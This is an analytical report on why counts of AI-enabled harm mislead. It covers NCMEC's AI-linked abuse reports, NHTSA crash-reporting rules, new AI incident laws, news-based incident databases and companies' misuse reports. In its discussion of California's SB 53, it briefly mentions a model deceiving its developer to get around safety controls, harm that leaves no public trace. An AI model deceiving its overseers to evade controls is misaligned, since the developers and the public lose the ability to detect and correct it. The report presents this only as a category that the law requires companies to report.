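The categories fall about 70,000 short of the remainder. NCMEC doesn't explain the gap, which might just be rounding. If "more than 1.5 million" means up to 1.6 million and "more than 1.1 million" means up to 1.2 million, the true remainder is between 300,000 and 500,000. If rounding isn't the cause, tens of thousands of reports have no category.

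Only 7,000 reports, or about 0.5% of the 1.5 million, clearly concern people who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC also uses a broader figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. Four-fifths of those reports are in the fourth row. Someone who feeds an abuse image into an AI tool has probably committed a serious crime even if the tool refuses the request. But 182,000 isn't a count of successful generation, because the published figures don't show how often the tool returned a new image rather than refusing.

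Of the 330,000 reports with a category, 40% are in the last row, where even NCMEC couldn't tell what the AI had done.

The figures are still misread when Amazon's reports are excluded. Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, presents an 8,411% "rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM". That is the growth from 4,700 to exactly 400,000, so the calculation leaves out Amazon's reports but counts every other AI-linked report as a report of AI-generated material. The four-digit precision is also spurious, since the rise would be about 6,900% if the non-Amazon total were 330,000.

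The baseline is also weak, because NCMEC's form had no option to flag AI-generated files until October 2023. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (November 2026) put the rise in its headline. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) handled the same data better, warning that reports aren't unique victims or images and that many don't establish what role AI played.

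### The files that companies didn't flag

The same clearinghouse also has evidence of a large undercount. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. The companies that sent the files had flagged just over 11,000. An analyst who relied on the companies' flags would have counted about one AI-generated file for every fourteen the staff found.

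This doesn't contradict the Amazon story, because Amazon's reports arrived without files, so they couldn't add to either number. No single multiplier could correct both the total of AI-linked reports and the total of flagged files. The first is too high as a measure of AI-generated material because one company used the mark for something else, and the second is too low because most companies rarely used the mark.

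The staff's figure is the best of NCMEC's numbers for AI-generated material because people looked at the files and judged them. It probably still misses some, because a convincing fake may pass for a photograph. It also counts files, and one offender can produce thousands. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material, but surveys of children suggest there are far more.

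For comparison, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline whose analysts assess images themselves, reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The counts were 6,310 and 4,512 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*), so the monthly rate was 2.8 times that of the previous year. Some of the increase could come from more searching, but none of it could come from a checkbox on a report form. The problem seems to be growing fast, but nowhere near 300-fold in two years.

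### What counts as a driverless-car crash

American crash reports use a much tighter definition. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert.

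For both technologies, a company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing (for automated driving systems only).

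Companies must include milder crashes of automated driving systems in a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below $1,000, they have to report a crash only if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. They never have to report driver-assistance crashes that don't meet the five-day criteria. In May 2026, NHTSA confirmed that it was keeping these thresholds for now, although it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

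The 30-second rule is much better than a checkbox. A vehicle's log can usually show whether the system was on, so nobody has to judge whether AI was "involved". The rule also prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. But it includes crashes the automation did nothing to cause, such as when a truck runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. The total therefore counts crashes with automation engaged, only some of which are AI-enabled harm.

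The $1,000 threshold has the opposite effect. NHTSA introduced it in 2025 to filter out minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary automated vehicle, because those reports had seldom helped its investigations. Sometimes, though, the automated vehicle is partly to blame, for example because it stopped abruptly where no human would have. Companies no longer have to report such a crash if the damage is small and nobody is hurt. An analyst who compares early 2025 with early 2026 should expect fewer reported minor crashes in 2026 for this reason alone.

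Reports of driver-assistance crashes are much less complete than reports of robotaxi crashes. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and monitors them through their sensors, but most cars with driver assistance are privately owned. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner contacts it, and that manufacturers differ widely in how much data their cars send back. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 95 from its cars' data and the other learns of 20 from customers, the first looks almost five times as dangerous.

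NHTSA's forecasts show how lopsided the data is. The agency expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance, although driver assistance is already on millions of cars and robotaxi fleets are tiny by comparison. Robotaxis spend more of the day on the road, but the stricter reporting thresholds and better sensors must explain a good part of the difference.

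NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Mileage is often available anyway because operators such as Waymo publish it, so analysts can calculate crashes per mile. They can't calculate a similar rate for abuse images, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many images people generate.

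Anyone can also check the crash data. NHTSA publishes the individual reports every month, with the company's name, the vehicle model and an identifier for matching several reports of one crash. Companies can ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Losing the written account is serious because it is usually the best clue to who was at fault. Still, an outsider could have noticed within weeks if a single operator had filed 78% of the crash reports for some odd reason.

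### Compulsory but confidential

Many compulsory reports never become public. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when a transaction looks like fraud or money laundering. These reports could fill the largest gap in blockchain data because they cover ordinary bank transfers. But federal law forbids a bank to tell the customer that it has filed one, and outside researchers can't read them. This secrecy avoids tipping off criminals and protects customers whom a bank wrongly suspects.

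In November 2024 FinCEN asked banks to include a standard keyword in any report about deepfake fraud. It said such reports had been increasing since 2023 but gave no number. FinCEN can search for the keyword to count the reports, but outsiders will know the count only if FinCEN publishes it. That count would miss deepfakes that bank employees didn't recognize, and it wouldn't distinguish a forged identity photo from a cloned voice.

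The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports on the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. The Act doesn't require these bodies to publish individual reports, and it obliges them to protect trade secrets. European regulators may therefore end up with the best data on AI incidents, while everyone else still relies on news coverage.

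### What the new AI incident laws will count

Mengesha and colleagues write that as of May 2026 no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI-specific incident reports. That overlooks California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts at the same time, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU, meanwhile, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, as The National Law Review describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

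| Law | Who must report | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
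| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the organizations using them | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |

The American and European terms sound alike but cover very different events. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The term also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

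That last category may prove the most valuable. A model that deceives its developer inside a laboratory harms nobody outside it and leaves no trace for a journalist to find, so without a legal duty to report it, the public might never hear of it. But nearly all everyday harm falls outside the definition. A father who wires money to a scammer using a cloned voice loses far less than $1 billion, and the developer of the voice software is unlikely to know about it. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify either, since nobody lost control of the model as the law defines it.

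The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes AI malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The chatbot case could therefore qualify. So could a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes, once the duties for high-risk systems apply. But a lender that never checks its model for discrimination will have nothing to report.

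*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that incident reporting can reveal harms that regulators didn't think to specify in advance. SB 53's narrow definition gives up most of that benefit, presumably in exchange for fewer and more serious reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, would keep the benefit by combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and submissions from the public. California does a little of this by letting the public report critical safety incidents, but the same narrow definition applies.

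California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of these incidents every year, starting in January 2027. The number of reported incidents may well be zero or close to it. That would be mildly reassuring about catastrophes, but it would be no evidence about fraud, self-harm or discrimination.

### Checking a compulsory count

Before using figures like these, an analyst should find out who has to file. NHTSA's order binds 106 named companies, so a startup that isn't on the list doesn't have to report its crashes. The CyberTipline has more than 2,000 registered companies, but only about 300 submitted anything in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and some may not have looked. The law applies only once a company becomes aware of the material, so how much a company reports depends on how much it scans.

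What triggers a report matters just as much, particularly if it has changed. The 2024 REPORT Act added child sex trafficking to what online platforms must report. Their trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty. A reader who didn't know about the law might think trafficking had grown more than twelvefold.

It helps to ask what a hurried employee or an automated script would enter in each field. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a model form with separate entries for the AI system's role in the incident, its intended use and its actual use. On that form, Amazon would have had no AI system to name as a contributor, so the misunderstanding would have been much less likely. People can still fill in a better form carelessly, so the share of blank or "unknown" answers is worth reporting next to any total.

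Checking for a dominant filer takes a few minutes and would have revealed the Amazon problem in July 2025. Five companies submit more than three-quarters of all CyberTipline reports, so a change at any one of them can move the national total. A comparison between years has to exclude the largest filer from each year. With Amazon's 1.1 million reports removed from 2025 only, AI-linked reports rose about sixfold from 2024. But Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were marked as AI-linked, such reports from other companies rose about elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000.

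Over-reporting also makes urgent reports harder to find, which the totals don't show. In 2025 NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, roughly one in every 400 it received. More than 10% of the industry's reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offense took place, and Amazon could account for up to half of those incomplete reports. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026, so the 2026 figures may not be comparable with those for 2025.

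Agencies that receive too many reports may respond by asking for fewer. NHTSA expects its revised crash order to take companies about 19,200 hours of work a year, down from 31,300 under the previous version. Part of the reduction comes from minor crashes that companies no longer have to report.

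## Reading news-based incident databases and AI companies' misuse reports

No one is required to report most AI-enabled harm, and for much of it the only public record is a news article or something an AI company chose to publish. Two catalogs use news articles to count incidents: the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build, and the OECD's monitor, which relies on software.

### From article to incident

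Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, and an editor then decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five criteria: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. Forecasts and general complaints about a product normally don't qualify. A voice-clone scam can qualify even if a bank employee stops the payment, because someone outside the system prevented the loss.

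The database's editors keep reports and incidents separate. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, they create an incident from the first article and add a regulator's later investigation to it as another report. In August 2024 the database held 3,545 reports on 721 incidents, according to *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025). A count of reports rather than incidents mostly measures how heavily the press covered each case.

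The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then from the articles. If the articles receive different labels, the event gets the most common one. To catch duplicates, another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor.

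The software adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage, such as reports that a victim's family has sued, is likely to become a separate incident. The robotaxi case could therefore be one incident in the AI Incident Database and two or three in the OECD's monitor. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabeling earlier entries, but until it finishes, a trend line that crosses that date mixes two methods.

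### Why one database is ten times the size of the other

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. Excluding the monitor's hazards removes 41% of the gap between the two counts and lowers the ratio from 10:1 to about 6:1. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* gives a count of 1,600 for the AI Incident Database at around the same time.

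Duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general problem instead of one case, explain some of the remaining gap. The best example is Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot self-harm cases. For 2025, it found 77 matches in the monitor and 12 in the AI Incident Database, again a ratio of about six to one. Cleaning left three cases in the monitor and six in the AI Incident Database.

That topic is probably extreme, because lawsuits keep the same few deaths in the news for months. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader check. In September 2026, the researchers combined both databases with a third news-based catalog, the AIAAIC Repository, and used AI models to screen the monitor's entries for actual harm and merge duplicates. This left 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, plus 6,129 that appeared only in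 the monitor. So the monitor finds many incidents that the other two miss. But OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,579 entries by late October, which suggests that only about a third are distinct incidents that the other catalogs lack.

The 20 entries at the top of the monitor's website on October 22, 2026 give an idea of the rest. Six were hazards, including a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses and a demonstration of a humanoid robot. Three concerned the same security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. AI had discovered the flaws, and the software labeled one entry a hazard and the other two incidents. It also labeled a series of Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centers an incident, because the strikes damaged AI systems. The AI Incident Database's causal test would probably have excluded the strikes. But the same page had a Brazilian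 newspaper's complaint that Meta's automated moderation had wrongly removed its election posts. A volunteer reading the American press could easily miss that complaint.

Even with perfectly clean data, a database's editors have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. Self-driving car crashes often get separate entries, so if the scandal is one incident, two minor collisions add twice as much to the database's total.

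Counting victims instead of incidents can overstate harm. Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate how many harms each matching entry in the AI Incident Database described. The estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite stories, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

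### Who submits, and what the press covers

By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 84% came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents published by May 2024. One of the four, Atherton, had submitted 23%. If a contributor that active stopped for a year and nobody replaced them, the incident count would drop noticeably without any change in harm.

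Another 4% of the incidents had come from AIAAIC. The catalogs therefore draw partly on each other, which complicates using their overlap to estimate how many incidents they missed.

Most contributors submit an article because they happened to read it, so the database also reflects what their usual outlets choose to cover. The Guardian was the most common source in May 2024. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language coverage of AI risks in six countries and found that the emphasis varied by country. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use, and left-leaning ones to socioeconomic and environmental risks. Volunteers who read only one side of the American press would build a database with a different ranking of harms, even if every article were accurate.

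Some victims also have better access to reporters than others. Ledford found 600 American entries in the OECD's monitor that listed workers as affected, and warned that relying on news probably gives too much weight to sectors such as entertainment. Reporters covered the Hollywood strikes over AI heavily, but they are much less likely to write about a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm. Children's own accounts are even less likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related incidents from all three catalogs. Each had come through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

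Journalists' interests also change over time. An analysis published by the AI Incident Database found that robots were among the database's most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018, and that coverage of them then fell sharply, which it attributed to a shift in journalists' focus. More recent trends could have the same cause. According to TIME, reports of malicious AI use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. There may have been less discrimination that year, or editors may have considered it less newsworthy after earlier coverage.

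The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts stories from the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. It finds that some themes have gained share, some have lost it, and others have risen and fallen repeatedly. A theme's share can fall even as its number of stories grows. For example, if privacy stories rise from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,500, their share drops from 10% to 6%.

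The OECD also compares incidents with the total volume of AI news. In January, a conference presentation by the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising but that their rate per AI news event was stable. The monitor's website now reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. This is evidence that growing interest in AI explains part of the rise in raw counts. But the share is a poor measure of safety because its denominator is AI news, not AI use. In a year with many stories about product launches and the stock market, the share would fall even if AI did as much damage as before.

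*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the AI Incident Database in an index of AI incidents, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI brings more incidents to light, but as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. According to the paper, underreporting is probably much the larger effect. Nobody has measured the balance, which presumably differs between harms. News outlets will still cover a new kind of harm, but they will give less coverage to a familiar one, such as another lawyer filing invented citations.

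Incident counts for recent months require particular caution because articles often appear long after the harm. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of this delay and a leaderboard of submitters, which analysts can check before drawing a trend line.

### Do companies' filings fill the gap?

Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks in their filings, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In principle, these filings could reveal problems that journalists miss. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well the filings cover the problems that journalists found.

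The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. An AI model sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of both. Of the 9,001 incidents in the combined databases, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings from before and after the event. An incident counted as disclosed if a filing named the same type of risk, even if the filing never mentioned the incident.

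By this lenient standard, half of the incidents (950) involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms in the study's social system category, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

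The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, so filings can't replace news-based databases as a source of cases. Filings are better evidence of what companies think could cost them money.

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. This bias probably makes the 50% figure too low for listed companies in general, since the share of undisclosed risks would presumably be higher if the press covered smaller companies as thoroughly as it covers Alphabet. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137.

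The study also provides little evidence about fraud. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, mostly because news reports often don't identify the company behind the AI tool. OpenAI is missing too because it had no such filings to examine, although Alphabet is the only listed company with more recorded incidents.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies can observe some misuse that no journalist could find. If someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to write phishing emails, the company running the service may be able to detect it from the conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on malicious use. A Google report from May 2026 covers attackers who use AI to exploit software vulnerabilities and break into networks.

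AI companies' misuse reports often explain in detail how an attack worked, but the incidents they describe are hard to count. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. An analyst could reasonably record this as one campaign, about thirty attempts or a handful of harms. A company's misuse statistics may also include bans that prevented harm, such as when it bans a scammer before any message goes out.

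The number of cases a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a service in one year and 8,000 do so in the next. In the first year, the company has 10 investigators who each catch 20 accounts, so it bans 200. In the second year, it has 20 more investigators who are equally productive, so it bans 600. Detected misuse has tripled while actual misuse has fallen by a fifth. If the company publishes its ten most interesting cases each year, someone who counts published cases will see no change.

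*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic in its incident index, and notes that their figures reflect investment in detection, include prevented harms and may follow criteria that change over time. It argues that these figures inflate the index, so its finding that incidents have declined relative to usage is conservative. That holds only if the inflation has grown, since a constant bias wouldn't affect the trend. If the companies have become more selective about what they publish, some of the decline may not be real.

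Companies also have a reason to report some kinds of harm and not others. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harms caused by a company's product can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. A report about foreign hackers carries less of this risk, because the hackers are clearly at fault and the company caught them. AI companies' reports are therefore likely to overrepresent misuse compared with their products' own failures.

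AI companies can publish more useful data than a selection of cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. This is a rate for a defined group, so researchers can compare it over time if the method stays the same. It measures users in distress, not harm done by the chatbot, but it is far more informative about scale than the handful of cases in the news. For misuse, a company could similarly publish how many randomly selected accounts it reviewed and what share broke the rules.

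### Misuse of downloaded models

People can download many capable AI models and run them on their own computers, and the developer then normally has no record of what they do. Others, such as a cloud provider that hosts the model, may be able to see some of the use, but no company has logs covering all users. The developer also can't ban offenders, who may be able to remove the model's safeguards.

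The OECD's monitor includes an example from October 2026, when attackers hijacked unprotected servers running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models. The hijacking made the news, but if the attackers then used those models to write scam messages, the models' developers would have had no way of knowing.

A company can't see misuse of models that people download and run themselves, which can make its safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose 600 scammers use a company's hosted service and 400 use downloaded models. The company improves its detection, and 300 of the 600 switch to downloaded models. The number of scammers on its service falls by half, but there are still 1,000 scammers. Some of those who switched may be less productive with a weaker model, so the improved detection could still have done some good, but the company can't tell how much from its own data.

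Such shifts lower the figures, while hiring more investigators raises them. An outsider who doesn't know the size of either effect can't tell whether a change in a company's misuse count overstates or understates the change in actual misuse.

### Choosing a source for the question

A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how it happened, even if the case comes from a very biased source. Someone training bank staff to recognize deepfakes, for example, can learn a lot from these databases without worrying about how the cases were sampled.

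The sources can also set a minimum, but only for what they count. A cleaned list from the AI Incident Database gives a minimum number of publicly alleged incidents, some of which may not have involved AI. A company's count of banned accounts gives a minimum for detected rule-breaking, but not for harm, because the company may have stopped every attempt.

| Source | Useful for | Can't support |
|---|---|---|
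| AI Incident Database | Finding mechanisms and documented cases | Rates of harm or safety comparisons between companies |
| OECD monitor | Spotting new stories quickly and tracking media attention | Counts of cases, unless someone first removes hazards, duplicates and composite stories |
| Filings to US investors | Seeing which AI risks listed companies consider financially important | Counts of harm |
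| AI companies' misuse reports | Learning how attackers use hosted models | Trends in total misuse, or anything about most use of downloaded models |

A count of zero incidents is the hardest result to interpret. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records isn't evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents. If the AI Incident Database has no cases of an algorithm wrongly cutting welfare payments in some country, the algorithm may work well, or it may have made errors that nobody there was in a position to notice.

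## Finding the harms that no source counts

Incident records contain little about the harms they omit, so an analyst has to start from the places where people use AI and work toward the records.

### Building a coverage table

The first step is to list the activities in which people use AI and the populations those activities affect. Purchasing records, vendors' customer lists and official inventories are reasonable starting points, but all have gaps. For example, New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State New York's (2026) account of a state audit. No inventory covers how people use AI at home.

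The list should include people who never use the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a case at a Spanish school where students used an app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls didn't use the app, so a list of users' problems would leave them out.

The next step is to identify the plausible harms in each activity. Employers discriminated, police arrested the wrong people and doctors wrote down the wrong dose long before AI, so it helps to ask what already went wrong and whether AI could make it more common or harder to spot.

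For each harm, the analyst then asks who would notice it, who would know that AI was involved, who would record it and who would publish it. Each answer should be a particular person or office with a reason to act, because when the best available answer is "someone at the company", usually nobody would do it.

Each pairing of an activity and a harm gets one of three marks. It is counted if a routine source should contain most cases, partly counted if a routine source contains some, and uncounted if there is no routine source, even if a few cases have become known by chance. The marks below are for the United States.

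| Activity and harm | Who would notice? | Who would know AI was involved? | Who would write it down? | Who would publish it? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi puts someone in the hospital | The injured person and the operator | The operator, from the car's log | The operator, by law | NHTSA | Counted |
| A lawyer cites an invented case | The opponent or the judge | The court, by inference | The court | The court | Partly counted |
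| A deepfake advertises a fake investment | The victim, after paying | The victim, sometimes | The FBI, if the victim complains | The FBI, as a total | Partly counted |
| Students make fake nudes of a classmate | Other students, then the victim | The students | The school or a platform, perhaps | NCMEC, if a platform reports it | Partly counted |
| Software rejects a qualified applicant | Nobody, since the applicant sees only a rejection | The employer and the vendor | The software, if it stores scores | Nobody | Uncounted |
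| A false face match leads to an arrest | The arrested person | The police | The police, sometimes without mentioning the match | A lawyer or journalist, if the case reaches one | Uncounted |
| A partner uses AI to monitor or impersonate a victim | The victim, sometimes | The abuser | A helpline or the police, as stalking | Nobody | Uncounted |
| AI adds an error to a medical note | A later doctor, perhaps | The doctor who used the tool | Usually nobody | Nobody | Uncounted |

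An uncounted cell should never be treated as zero. Spreadsheets make this mistake easy because they ignore empty cells when summing, which has the same effect as counting them as zeros. Suppose one activity has 900 recorded harms, another has 100 and three more are blank. The spreadsheet will show a total of 1,000 harms, 90% of them in the first activity. But 1,000 is only the total for the two counted activities, so the total for all five is at least 1,000, and there is no basis for calculating any activity's share.

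Entering "unknown" in the cell is safer, and sometimes that entry should stay. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat that refusal as a finding.

### Why nobody writes it down

Some harms build up gradually, with no single event to report. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may write worse after two years, though nothing went wrong on any particular day. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and they warn that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either catalog. Harm spread thinly over many people may also go unreported. If a pricing algorithm overcharges a million customers by a dollar each, none of them has much reason to complain.

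Other victims know what happened but stay silent. A man who sent his savings to a chatbot he took for a girlfriend may be too ashamed to tell his children, let alone the police. A victim who lives with the offender may be afraid to speak up.

Institutions have their own reasons to keep harms quiet. A hospital may settle with an injured patient on the condition that neither side discusses it. If the patient has already sued, the complaint is probably in the court's files, but a settlement reached before a lawsuit may leave no public record. A consulting firm that finds invented sources in its own report would rather send the client a corrected version than announce the mistake.

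Some contributors to the AI Incident Database told Mengesha and colleagues that they use machine translation to find cases reported in languages other than English, but this method can't find harms that no journalist has covered.

The table should list, next to each uncounted cell, why the harm goes uncounted, because different causes need different remedies. A legal duty to report can make a company disclose a harm it finds embarrassing, but it won't help a victim who doesn't know that software made the decision, which is the main difficulty in counting harms in hiring.

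### Rejected by software or by a person?

Workday sells software that thousands of organizations use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its screening features and, by his account, getting none of them. According to a May 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, four other applicants each reported at least one "automated" rejection for a job they were qualified for. But an automated email doesn't show that software made the decision, because a recruiter can reject someone with one click and have the system send the email.

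More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the group. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't.

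The court hasn't ruled on these arguments, and the second is weaker than it looks. People join a lawsuit about rejections because employers rejected them, so their accounts will describe rejections whether or not the software had any effect. A useful comparison would cover everyone who applied and check whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the feature was on than where it was off. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages.

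The figure of 15,000 doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because Workday's AI may never have scored some of them, and others it did screen out will never hear of the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that, by Workday's account, the affected group could number in the hundreds of millions. Workday has a reason to describe the group as huge, since it wants the judge to find it unmanageable, but nobody can check the number. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that employers don't have to disclose AI screening, vendors don't report how much of it they do, and no regulator counts it.

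New York City is an exception on disclosure. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants about the tools. Yet the city received only two complaints in two years, according to a state audit summarized in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Employers may have broken the law more often than the two complaints suggest. When the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies themselves, they found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The auditors also made 12 test calls to see where complaints were sent, and only three went to the right place.

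Misrouted calls can't explain why there were so few complaints, though. Even if misrouting had lost three-quarters of them, the two that arrived would imply only about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people. Either there was little to complain about or most applicants didn't know they could complain. The second explanation has some support, since applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them, according to a state comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). However, the audit doesn't show that the tools discriminated, because an employer can break the disclosure rules while using a fair tool.

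Hiring software may have stored applicants' scores, so a court or regulator could still count the hiring decisions. This gives hiring an advantage over most other sectors where harms are rarely reported.

### Arrested after a face match

Police use face recognition software to search a database of photos for the faces most similar to a picture of a suspect. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false match. The most recent addition to the list shows how a match can disappear from the record.

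In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of a fraudster to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with her name.

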